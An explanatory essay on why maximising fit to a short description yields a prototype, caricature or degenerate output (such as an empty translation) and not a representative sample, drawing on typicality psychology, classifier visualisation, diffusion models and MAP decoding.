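# Why maximising fit to a short description returns the prototype and not a sample of what the description allows

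## A description allows many outputs, and a score ranks them

The description "a bird" is equally true of a penguin and a robin, but a system that searches for the best match to it tends to return something like a robin, even when the search is repeated. Image generators, 3D generators and language models all show some version of this narrowing. People do something similar. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* describes a person who hears that there is a bird in the yard and pictures a small songbird, not a turkey.

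The outputs a description allows are different from what a search for the best match returns. A few definitions help explain the difference.

### The set, the score and the shares

A description (d for short) is a short text that says what somebody wants, such as "a bird" or "a joke about coffee". Its acceptable set contains every output that the text, read literally, allows. Similarly, one old tradition in the philosophy of language takes the meaning of a sentence to be the set of situations in which it is true. In *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, Young, Lai and colleagues (2014) applied this idea to images. They defined a caption's "visual denotation" as the set of images it truthfully describes, and estimated these sets using 31,783 everyday photographs with five captions each. They used simple rules to make the captions more general, for instance by dropping "on the beach"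 or replacing "poodle" with "dog". Each change keeps the set the same or enlarges it, since every picture of a poodle running on the beach is also a picture of a dog running.

Young and colleagues' procedure produced about 1.75 million descriptions, roughly 87% of which fitted a single photograph. Only 161 fitted more than 1,000 photographs each, and those were very short, like "woman standing" and "person walk street". The counts are rough, since the rules found 234 photographs for "play soccer" and only 119 for "soccer game". All the sets would also be vastly larger if they included everything an image generator could produce. Even so, it is clear enough that a description fits more images when words are removed.

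A description separates the outputs it allows from those it doesn't, without ranking the ones it allows. If every acceptable output gets the same score, all the birds tie for best match, and the result depends on where the search started. A system that searches for the best match therefore needs a fit score, a number that measures how well an output matches the description. There are several ways to build one, and they can rank different outputs first, but the usual fit scores all give different numbers to different acceptable outputs.

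Outputs also differ in how common they are. The base distribution, p(x), says how often each output x occurs before anyone applies a description. Throw out everything the description is false of, rescale what remains so that it sums to one, and you have the conditional distribution:

p(x|d) = p(x) / (total p of the acceptable set), for x in the acceptable set, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 photographs in a collection show a bird, and 40 of those show a robin. Then p(robin) is 0.04, and p(robin | "a bird") is 0.40.

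### Three rules for choosing

With these pieces in place, a system can choose its output in three quite different ways.

- Maximise: return the output with the highest fit score.
- Sample: draw an output at random in proportion to a stated distribution, for instance p(x|d).
- Accept anything above a threshold: fix a passing score in advance and take any output that reaches it.

In an invented example, the conditional distribution given "a bird" is robin 0.40, sparrow 0.30, eagle 0.15, ostrich 0.10 and penguin 0.05. Each bird's fit score is its probability.

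Maximising returns the robin every time, although 60% of the birds in the collection are something else. Sampling returns the robin 40% of the time and the penguin 5% of the time. With a passing score of 0.10, the threshold rule rejects the penguin and accepts the other four, but doesn't specify which of them to return. If candidates arrive at random from the collection and the system keeps the first one that passes, it returns the robin 42% of the time. If the system works down a list sorted by score, it returns the robin every time. A threshold therefore doesn't determine how often each bird is returned unless someone also specifies how the candidates arrive, which matters a good deal when people propose thresholds as a policy for powerful optimisers.

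A 2022 position paper, *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, proposes that image systems should give users a range of images wide enough to convey the different readings a text allows. This is in effect a case against maximising fit when generating pictures, though it leaves open how common each reading should be in the range.

### Between sampling and maximising: the sharpening exponent

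Plenty of real systems sit somewhere between a faithful sample and a strict maximum. One number is enough to describe the positions in between. Raise every share to a power γ, the sharpening exponent, and rescale so that the results sum to one again:

p_γ(x|d) = p(x|d)^γ / Σ p(x′|d)^γ, where the sum runs over all outputs x′ in the acceptable set.

For γ = 2, the robin's 0.40 becomes 0.16, the sparrow's 0.30 becomes 0.09, and so on down to the penguin's 0.0025. The five squares add up to 0.285, so the robin's share is 0.16 divided by 0.285, or 56%.

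| | Sampling (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | Maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 40% | 56% | 80% | 100% |
| Sparrow | 30% | 32% | 19% | 0% |
| Eagle | 15% | 8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Ostrich | 10% | 4% | 0.08% | 0% |
| Penguin | 5% | 0.9% | 0.002% | 0% |

Sharpening has a strong effect because it raises the odds between any two birds to the power γ. Robins outnumber penguins 8 to 1 in the collection, so the odds become 64 to 1 at γ = 2 and 32,768 to 1 at γ = 5. The sparrow starts close behind the robin, and its probability rises slightly before it falls. At γ = 0 all five birds would be equally likely, and as γ grows without limit the rule approaches maximising.

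The penguin stays in the acceptable set at every finite γ, so it will eventually turn up given enough draws. At γ = 5 that takes about 41,000 draws on average, so users will effectively never see it.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for language models after training on human preferences. In this derivation, when many answers are equally good, an exponent γ above 1 breaks the tie in favour of the answer that was already the most probable, and as γ grows only that answer remains. The paper gives the example of a model that receives the same request for a joke about coffee five times and replies each time with the same pun about a coffee that got mugged.

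### What the words leave undecided

In information theory, entropy measures how much a description such as "a bird" leaves open, in units of bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to find out which output came up, if they chose the questions as well as possible. The formula is H = −Σ p(x|d) log₂ p(x|d), which gives 2.01 bits for the five birds. Someone who asks "Is it a robin?", then "a sparrow?", then "an eagle?", then "an ostrich?", and stops at the first yes or after the fourth no, needs an average of 2.05 questions, which is close to the entropy.

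The description leaves about 2 bits undecided, and these must be settled to produce a particular bird. Sampling settles them by chance, whereas maximising picks the highest-scoring bird every time, so its output has zero entropy. Sharpening is in between, leaving about 1.5 bits of variety at γ = 2 and about 0.8 at γ = 5. Under maximising, someone who wanted a robin, someone who would have been happy with any bird and someone who never thought about species all get the same result.

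Adding words to a description reduces how much the choice of rule matters. "A flightless bird" narrows the example to the ostrich and the penguin, with shares of two thirds and one third, which leaves 0.92 bits of entropy. "A flightless bird that lives on ice" leaves only the penguin and zero bits, so all three rules agree, provided the threshold is low enough to include the penguin. The choice of rule matters in proportion to what the words leave open, so it matters most for short descriptions. Extra words can never enlarge the acceptable set, but they lower the entropy only on average. If they rule out an option that had most of the share, the remaining options may have higher entropy than the original set.

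A description of a real picture leaves open much more than the species, including the pose, light, background and angle. Some of these features hardly vary in practice, even though the description doesn't specify them. In the photographs of Young and colleagues, someone eating lunch was also sitting in 96% of cases. A sampler would occasionally show a person standing to eat, which a maximiser would never do.

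Tests on image generators fit this picture, with some complications. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that the variety of generated images falls as prompts get longer, steeply at first and then more gently. It gives the same explanation as above, that each added token (a word or piece of a word) narrows the set of images that satisfy the prompt. It models this as a linear fall in entropy as the constraints get stronger, which it assumes rather than measures. A strict maximiser would show no variety at any prompt length, so these generators must still be sampling to a fair degree. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) also assumes that diverse images are easier to find for short prompts. Its method of choosing better starting points raised variety for prompts of every length from 21 characters to over 500, without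 reducing how well the images matched the text. So even the long prompts allowed images that the ordinary generator wasn't producing.

However, a longer description does not always contain more information. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) tested how well one image model could recreate a given picture from four captions of increasing length. The longer captions did no better, because the extra prose elaborated on content already there. With captions made of named fields, the reconstructions steadily improved as more groups of fields were added. A hundred words of atmosphere around "a bird" may leave nearly as many bits unspecified as the two words alone.

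Sameness also has a cause unrelated to the choice of rule. *GRADE* (2024), a study that measures variety in image generators, found limited diversity on underspecified prompts and traced it to the training data. It sampled 100 image-caption pairs that mention a thing without stating some attribute, and the images mostly showed the most common value of that attribute. Bananas, for example, tended to be yellow. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal. A plausible reason is that people write "green banana" when the banana is green but just "banana" when it's yellow. If so, a model learns which pictures go with the word, which is a narrower set than the pictures the word is true of. Even a perfectly faithful sampler would then return mostly yellow bananas, and a maximiser would skew the distribution further.

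### Why a test for membership also ranks the members

This matters because acceptable outputs can differ in how well they fit a description. Psychologists have good evidence that people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. Eleanor Rosch found in 1975 that English speakers rate robins and canaries as more typical birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as more typical furniture than clocks and vases, as *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) recounts. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that the most prototypical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. The second part of that finding is suggestive, because attributes that other categories lack are also what one would look for when deciding whether a thing belongs to the category.

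The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that category membership and typicality must have separate bases, because a robin and a penguin are both fully birds, yet the robin is more typical. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replies that this doesn't follow. A teacher can mark the same exam pass or fail and also give it a grade, and two students who both pass may have very different grades. In Hampton's threshold model, membership and typicality both depend on similarity to the category. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership climbs from 0 to 1 around the borderline and then stays flat. The robin and the penguin are both similar enough to be full members, but the robin is more similar and therefore more typical.

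To support this, Hampton reanalysed judgements of 482 items in 17 categories. The probability that people said an item belonged to a category rose with its rated typicality along an S-shaped curve, much as the model predicts. He also lists known cases where typicality and categorisation diverge, without claiming to explain them. The exam analogy is still a very good account of how one scale can serve both purposes.

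Applied to machines, this idea gives the thesis that the evidence has to support. A score built to tell members from non-members also ranks the members, and maximising it returns the highest-ranked member, even if whoever built the score only wanted to know which outputs qualify.

Scores from human judges can also favour the prototype. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) compares two ways of finding out what people have in mind when they hear a word, and at first evaluates the results by how well they fit the word. The paper acknowledges that this evaluation rewards highly prototypical examples, and that a method with high scores may be worse at exploring the category. But many of the more exploratory method's samples looked unrelated to the word.

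*Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) is the most direct test for neural networks. It took three image classifiers trained only to give the right label, and compared the strength of each classifier's response with typicality ratings from 30 people, for 16 pictures in each of eight categories. The average rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was between 0.63 and 0.67. The fit was weaker for some categories, such as teapots, where the correlation ran from 0.07 to 0.38. One network also ranked decorative couch pillows above ordinary bed pillows, perhaps because its training images contained few bed pillows. The study used pictures chosen to span as wide a range as possible, which probably makes the order easier to predict.

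Later results are weaker. *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) used data in which people saw five pictures from one category and chose the most and least typical. The best of 15 models predicted both choices 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% by chance and a ceiling of 32.75% set by disagreement among people. Linear scores were best at classifying but not at predicting typicality, and by construction they give extreme examples higher scores than central ones.

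The result hardest to reconcile with any simple version of the thesis concerns CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. In *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) averaged CLIP's scores over pictures of each kind of thing in 27 categories, and compared the resulting order with how readily people name each kind. The mean rank correlation was 0.095, which is close to zero. When they compared only CLIP's representations of the words, it was 0.41. Lake's group had ranked pictures within a kind, such as mugs, while Vemuri and colleagues ranked kinds within a category, such as birds, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But it is much safer to claim that a score ranks the members than that it ranks them as people would. A search that maximised CLIP's score for "a bird" might well return something other than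 a robin, and it would return that same bird, or the same few, however many times someone ran it.

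## Three kinds of best fit: the commonest, the most distinctive and the most central

The chicken is the most numerous bird in the world, but few people would picture one on hearing "a bird". The word "prototype" can mean the most common member of a category, the one hardest to mistake for anything else, or the one in the middle of the category. These are often much the same, which is probably why people use one word for all three. But each corresponds to a different score, and a system that maximises one score may return something very different from a system that maximises another.

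- Commonness, p(x|d), is how often the output x occurs among the things the description is true of.
- Distinctiveness, p(d|x), is how likely the description is to be true, given the output. Classifiers estimate this.
- Centrality is how close the output lies to a central point of the category, on some measure of similarity.

Bayes' rule connects the first two:

p(d|x) = p(d) × p(x|d) / p(x)

Since p(d) is the same for every output, distinctiveness rises and falls with the ratio p(x|d)/p(x). An output gets a high score if it is much more common among members than in general, even if it is rare in both.

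If a description is either true or false of each output, p(d|x) is 1 for every acceptable output, so they all tie. Real scores have two properties, either of which produces a ranking. They depend on only some features of the output, which creates a ranking since a long neck, for example, doesn't determine what kind of bird has it. Networks also learn the scores from captions, as with the yellow bananas in the previous section.

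### One feature, different answers

Suppose the description is "a wading bird" and the score depends only on neck length. In this invented example, neck lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for wading birds, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for all other birds.

The commonest neck length among wading birds is 2.00. To find the most distinctive, compare the two bell curves:

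log [p(x|d) / p(x|not d)] = log 2 − 2(x − 2)² + x²/2

Distinctiveness rises with this quantity, whatever share of birds are waders. The quantity's slope is −4(x − 2) + x, which is zero at x = 8/3, or about 2.67. Only about 9% of wading birds have a longer neck than that.

A neck of 2.67 is 41% as common as one of 2.00 among waders, but only 21% as common among other birds, so the longer neck is better evidence that a bird is a wader. If one bird in ten is a wader, the probability that a bird is a wader rises from 62% at a neck length of 2.00 to 76% at 2.67. It falls to 18% by 4.00, because neck length varies less among waders and their numbers therefore drop faster as necks get longer. Maximising distinctiveness therefore gives a caricature, a wader with an exaggerated neck.

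The amount of exaggeration depends on how much the members vary. If their neck lengths have standard deviation s, the most distinctive neck length is 2/(1 − s²).

| Standard deviation of wading birds | Most distinctive neck | Wading birds with a longer neck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.13 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 2.67 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 4.57 | 0.03% |
| 0.90 | 10.53 | effectively none |
| 1.00 | no maximum | not applicable |

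In the first row, the caricature is close to the prototype. In the fourth row, it is a bird that has never existed, but a classifier using these curves would be more than 99.9% confident that it is a wader. When the two groups vary equally, the logarithm of the ratio is the straight line 2x − 2, so a longer neck always scores higher. Inbar and Golan's linear scores favour extreme examples for the same reason.

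The centre of this feature is also at 2.00, because a bell curve is symmetrical and has one peak. The most common and most central members differ when a category is lopsided or has several clusters. If half of all pets were cats and half were dogs, the most central pet would be midway between a cat and a dog, and nobody owns such an animal. When there are many dimensions, even the single most probable output can look unlike an ordinary member.

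### What people mean by a good example

Psychologists who study typicality ask people to rate it directly. Rosch and Mervis told their subjects that a retriever or a German shepherd is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which dog one would like to own. The subjects then rated on a seven-point scale how well each item fitted their idea or image of the category. Rosch and Mervis didn't mention frequency, distinctiveness or averages in these instructions, so researchers can use the ratings to test which of them matters.

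Rosch and Mervis had 400 students list the attributes of 120 items, 20 from each of six categories such as fruit and vehicles. Each attribute scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's "family resemblance" was the sum of its attributes' scores. The rank correlation between family resemblance and rated typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included a horse and an elevator, had two.

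This measure is closest to centrality. It counts each kind of thing once, no matter how many individuals it has, so having more chickens in the world wouldn't make the chicken a more typical bird.

A second experiment supports distinctiveness more strongly. Another 400 students named three categories for each item. The more typical an item was, the more its own category dominated the answers, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.83. Rosch and Mervis also restate their theory in terms of "cue validity", the frequency of an attribute in one category divided by its total frequency across all the relevant categories. If the categories cover everything, cue validity is p(d|x) for a single attribute.

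Rosch and Mervis expected the two measures to agree because they thought natural categories form in a way that makes them easy to tell apart. That expectation is reasonable for the wading birds when the standard deviation is 0.25, because the central neck and the most distinctive neck are then nearly the same. Ratings of tight, well-separated categories therefore can't show which one people have in mind, so the correlations support centrality without ruling out distinctiveness. The correlations also come from natural categories, where nobody can vary one measure while holding the other fixed.

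In some categories, the best example is far from average. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued this in 1985 for categories that people put together for a purpose, such as "foods to eat on a diet". The best member is the one closest to the ideal, which here means having hardly any calories, and an average diet food has considerably more. As with the caricature, the best example lies near one end of a scale, but here the reason is that a food with no calories serves the dieter's purpose better, whether or not it is easier to recognise as diet food. Descriptions like "a terrifying monster" or "a cosy cottage" may work in the same way, so people who rate how well a picture fits them could well prefer an extreme one, and they wouldn't be mistaken.

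### Whether the words lie at the centre

Many systems score an image by comparing its embedding with that of the text. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a network computes for an image or a text so that things that belong together get similar lists. We can treat each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

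This looks like centrality, with the text standing in for the centre of the category. Rosch and Mervis report a similar result in people. For each category, 15 people rated the similarity of every pair drawn from 20 items and the category's name. In the resulting map of similarities, the name and the most prototypical items were nearest the centre. Items with more family resemblance lay closer to the centre, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.95 across five categories.

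A network places the text near the centre of the members only under certain conditions. If the arrows for the text and the members are all scaled to length 1, the average similarity between the text and the members is the dot product t·m, where t is the text's arrow and m is the average of the members' arrows. The dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers) is largest when t points the same way as m. So if training only raised the similarity between "a bird" and the pictures captioned that way, the text would point at the centre of those pictures. For that to be the centre of birds in general, the pictures would also have to be a representative sample of birds, which captions don't guarantee.

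CLIP, the image-and-text model from the previous section, doesn't satisfy the first condition. Its training raises the similarity of matching images and captions and lowers the similarity of mismatched ones. Lowering the similarity of mismatched pairs pushes the arrow for "a bird" away from pictures of everything else, potentially past the centre of the birds. In theory, the best possible score under this kind of training is the logarithm of p(x|d)/p(x), plus a constant, so it measures distinctiveness even though the calculation looks like a distance from a centre. A real network only approximates this score, because the angle between two arrows can't express every possible ratio.

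An arrow can point in exactly the right direction and still be some way from any actual picture. If the images all lie to one side of the text, the nearest image is at the edge of their cluster. These are possible reasons why CLIP's ranking of birds and other kinds was so weakly related to people's, though Vemuri and colleagues' result doesn't show which was responsible.

### Why a pet fish is not halfway between a pet and a fish

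Osherson and Smith argued in 1981 that what fits a description best does not change in a predictable way when a word is added. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, illustrates the problem with "pet fish". A goldfish or a guppy is a good match for the phrase, but it has little in common with typical pets such as cats and dogs, or with typical fish such as cod and trout.

They criticised a rule from fuzzy set theory, which gives each object a degree of membership in a concept, between 0 and 1. Under this rule, an object's membership in a combined concept such as "pet fish" is the lower of its memberships in "pet" and "fish", so a guppy could never be a better example of a pet fish than of a fish.

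The original argument relied on intuition, so Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, collected ratings. They showed pictures of 48 objects to three groups of 20 people, who rated on a ten-point scale how good an example each was of an adjective, a noun or the two together. Predictions based on the separate ratings failed most clearly when the adjective counted against the noun, as "brown" counts against "apple". Such objects averaged 6.93 for the adjective and 3.54 for the noun, but 8.52 for the combination. Taking the lower of the two ratings predicts 3.54 and averaging them predicts about 5.2, both far below the actual rating.

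Guppies and goldfish turned out to be poor examples. When later researchers collected ratings, people did not find them more typical of pet fish than of fish. The brown apple still makes the point, but the point is about a rule for combining concepts. Kamp and Partee (1995) argue in *Prototype theory and compositionality* that many of the problems come from fuzzy set theory and not from prototypes as such.

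We can find the most common pet fish by counting only the animals that are both pets and fish. Goldfish could be 2% of pets and a tiny fraction of fish and still be most of the pet fish. Looking for something between the best example of a pet and the best example of a fish doesn't work. Similarly, we can't predict what a system will return for "a brown apple" from what it returns for "apple" and for "brown", because the best fit for the whole phrase can be an object that ranks low for each word alone.

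### Classifiers run in reverse

Researchers have tested distinctiveness more directly by searching for the image that a classifier scores highest. The best-known experiments date from 2014 to 2017 and used networks that are small by today's standards, but they clearly show what this kind of search does.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from random noise and gradually changed the pixels to strengthen a network's response to "banana". This didn't work well until they constrained the image to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels. They then got recognisable images of bananas and several other objects.

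When Mordvintsev and colleagues used a neural network to generate pictures of dumbbells, the dumbbells had arms attached. The researchers suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, an arm was good evidence for the label, and an image optimised to fit the label would include one. The result is still a picture of a dumbbell, so it is in the acceptable set, but the description doesn't require an arm.

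Without any constraint, the results are much stranger. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to images and keeps a new one whenever it scores higher than the best so far for some label. One version changed pixels individually, and the other generated images from formulas that tend to produce regular patterns, such as symmetry and repetition. The researchers chose the second method partly because people selecting by eye had already used it to breed pictures that both humans and networks could recognise. They had hoped the search would produce recognisable images too.

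Changing individual pixels and generating regular patterns both produced unrecognisable images that a network trained on handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence. The pixel method needed fewer than 50 generations to do this. It was less effective on a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, where the median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had images at 99% or above. The regular patterns reached a median of 88% on that network after only 5,000 generations, similar to its confidence on natural photographs.

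Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search needed only the features that set a class apart, not all the features that its members typically have. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many of the images repeated the same element. When the researchers deleted some of the copies, confidence often fell a little, so the copies had been adding to the score. These images exaggerate distinctive features, as the wading bird with a ten-unit neck does, but the features no longer belong to a recognisable object.

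Nguyen and colleagues evolved images on one photograph classifier, then showed them to a second with the same design but different random starting values. The second gave the same top label in about 64% of cases, so the images were not simply quirks of one network. But both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6% of cases, so the search was also exploiting details of the first network.

Retraining the network with these images labelled as fakes made no difference for digits, even after 15 rounds, but for photographs it cut the network's median confidence in newly bred images from 88% to 12%. The retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable images from the human-bred collection as fakes, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing method.

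Maximising does not always return the same output. Different runs often found quite different images for the same class, probably because the score has a ceiling. Once confidence reaches 99.99%, there is hardly anything left to gain, and an enormous number of images are practically tied. The result then depends on where the search started and which changes it happened to try. So a maximiser can produce varied outputs if its score is flat enough at the top, but those outputs are still not a sample of starfish.

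Later researchers tried to add variety. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on finding out what parts of a network respond to, observes that optimisation generally gives a single extreme example, which can be misleading. The best image for one artificial neuron had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images together and added a diversity term, which rewards images for differing from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur, and photographs broadly confirmed this. It even responded to a photograph of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur.

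According to the article, the diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and may make the images differ in unnatural ways. For a neuron that responded to balls, the images showed several types of ball but did not cleanly separate footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. The term rewards any difference, regardless of whether or how often it occurs in the world.

The missing information is p(x). Nguyen and colleagues point out that their classifiers estimate only the probability of a label given an image. A model that also knew how probable the image was could discount its confidence in one that almost never occurs. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives the exact correction:

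log p(x|d) = log p(d|x) + log p(x) − log p(d)

Adding log p(x) to the log of a classifier's score makes the best fit the most common member of the class instead of the most distinctive. *Feature Visualization* notes that this combination recovers a generative model of the class. Requiring images to resemble natural ones, which made the bananas recognisable, was a crude version of the same correction. Guidance in image generators mixes the two scores in adjustable proportions, so it can produce anything from a typical member to a marked exaggeration.

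A system that maximises commonness or centrality will therefore tend to return a prototype, as long as the category has one main cluster and few dimensions. A system that maximises distinctiveness tends to return a caricature if its search is kept close to real images. Without that constraint, it can return an image the description doesn't allow. An embedding score such as CLIP's carries the same risk, because a network also computes the image's embedding, and an unconstrained search can find pixels whose embedding points in the right direction without showing a bird.

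## Why the single most probable output can look like no ordinary one

Maximising commonness returns a prototype when outputs have only a few dimensions. But a photograph has hundreds of thousands of colour values, and an essay has thousands of words. With that many dimensions, the single most probable output, the mode, can be very different from anything that turns up in practice, as the example of a biased coin shows.

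### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and somebody tosses it 100 times. Heads is more likely than tails on every toss, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is 11 million times smaller.

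But in practice nobody will see the 100 heads. Even at a billion sequences a second, they would take almost 500,000 years to come up on average. Only one sequence is all heads, whereas about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and those make up 8% of all results. About 97% of results have between 50 and 70 heads.

The most probable exact sequence is therefore all heads, while the most probable number of heads is 60, which is ordinary. The probability of getting 60 heads is the probability of one sequence with 60 heads multiplied by the number of such sequences. Someone who looks for the most probable sequence leaves out the number of sequences.

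Sharpening the distribution over sequences has a similar but milder effect. With an exponent of 2, the coin behaves as if it landed heads 69% of the time, and with an exponent of 5, 88% of the time. The results still vary, but nearly all have too many heads.

In information theory, the "typical set" is the set of outcomes that together have almost all of the probability. This has little to do with the typicality that psychologists ask people to rate. For a normal distribution in many dimensions, the typical set is a thin shell far from the peak. For example, if 10,000 independent numbers are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest where all of them are 0. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models, explains that the squares of the numbers in a sample average about 1. They therefore add up to about 10,000, which puts the sample about 100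 units from the centre. Nearly all samples lie between 97 and 103 units away, although the density at the centre is more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ times higher than at those distances.

If the numbers are pixel brightnesses, with 0 as mid-grey, every sample looks like television static and the most probable picture is a plain grey square. A picture can also have exactly the same density as an ordinary sample and look nothing like one, as a grey square with a single pixel at 100 does.

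### What image models return near the peak

Real photographs have far more structure than static, so their most probable version might not be equally dull. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, tested this on diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Their sampler runs normally until the picture reaches a chosen noise level, then stops adding randomness and moves towards the most probable noise-free picture given the noisy one.

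This method only approximates the peak, unless the pictures themselves follow a normal distribution. The researchers also derived an exact method, but each step would need at least 6,000 times as much computation, even for images 32 pixels wide. When they tested the approximation on a model of small photographs, its output was still more probable than all 512 ordinary samples they compared it with at each noise level.

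The pictures depended on the noise level at which the sampler stopped adding randomness:

- at high noise, they were blank;
- at moderate noise, they looked like cartoon drawings;
- at low noise, they were blurred.

The training data contained no cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues saw similar results with Stable Diffusion v2.1, a text-to-image model, but this is weaker evidence because its web training images include many drawings.

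A plausible explanation is that the search picks the plainest version of whatever the noisy picture leaves undecided. At high noise almost everything is undecided, so the picture comes out blank. At moderate noise the main shapes are there and only the textures are missing, so the picture looks like a cartoon. At low noise only the finest detail is undecided, and leaving it out blurs the picture.

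On FFHQ-256, a set of face photographs, the most probable outputs have a higher probability density than ordinary ones, by about five bits for each of the 196,608 colour values in a picture. Each bit doubles the density, so the total difference is almost a million doublings.

Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces, and the model's estimate of their likelihood always went up. They then compared likelihood with the size of the compressed image file, which measures roughly how much information a picture contains. Pictures with less information tended to have higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. That figure probably overstates the relationship, because it comes from 1,344 images, 192 at each of seven blur strengths, and so partly reflects the contrast between sharp pictures and extremely blurred ones.

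Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, found a correlation of up to 84% on a larger model, strongest when they measured the density of partly noisy pictures. The relationship also holds among ordinary samples, where more probable pictures are smoother and less probable ones have richer texture. Shrinking the starting noise towards zero, the centre of its normal distribution, gradually removes detail from the finished picture but keeps its content. Extremely improbable pictures, however, tend to be broken.

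Real photographs show the effect too. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) plots the probabilities that one model assigns to 50,000 photographs. The greyscale photographs score so much higher than the colour ones that they form a separate hump. A greyscale picture has the same value in all three colour channels, so far fewer greyscale pictures are possible. Each one can therefore have a higher probability than any colour picture, even if greyscale pictures are a small part of the collection.

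### The empty translation

Researchers in machine translation ran into the same problem earlier. A translation model gives a probability to each token and multiplies these to get the probability of the sentence. Practical systems look for the most probable translation with beam search, which builds sentences from left to right and keeps only the best few candidates at each step.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search for a model's most probable translation exactly. Adding a token can only lower a sentence's probability, so their program could discard any unfinished translation that was already less probable than the best finished one. When they ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of them.

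On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, exact search, which finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1, and beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search did better because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, also shows that quality peaks at ten candidates and that translations become too short with more.

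The empty string can easily become the most probable output. Suppose a model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.75, and gives the empty string 0.1%. The translation has a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, which is higher than the empty string's. If each token's probability drops to 0.70, the translation's probability falls to 0.08% and the empty string becomes more probable, although a sampler would still return it only about once in a thousand tries. According to *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020), a drop of about this size results from label smoothing, a common training technique designed to make the model less confident in each token.

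Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for failing to represent what a translation should contain. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on maximising. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from models trained without label smoothing. For most sentences, none of the samples was empty, and for the rest, an average of about 1.2 in 1,000 were. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and choice of words, whereas beam search translations were usually too short.

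Eikema and Aziz found that single samples were worse than beam search on average, so a translator shouldn't just sample. They got better results by drawing 30 samples and returning the one most similar, on average, to all the others. This matched or slightly beat beam search overall, although it was worse for English and German news. The rule still maximises something, but that something is centrality. An empty string scores badly because it resembles none of the other translations. Eikema and Aziz note that looking for the most probable translation is the special case in which two translations count as similar only if they are identical.

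The problem persists in better models, at least up to the sizes that researchers have searched exactly. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found that the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a general language model, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's most probable response wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer.

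Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would have this problem. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and the training data occasionally contains one of ten bad outputs instead. A bad output is then the most probable one unless these errors occur in fewer than about 8 in 10³⁰ examples. With only 20 good outputs, a good one would remain the most probable until the error rate reached one third. So the more good outputs a request allows, the lower the error rate at which a bad one becomes the most probable. I think this explains most of the cases above, though label smoothing shows that flaws in training can add to the problem.

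Excluding the odd outputs can be enough to make the most probable one ordinary. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, Yoshida and colleagues' translation model gave the empty string a probability of about 0.04%, five times that of the most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The most probable outputs at other fixed lengths were also fluent when the length allowed a full sentence, but the researchers could only search up to 12 tokens.

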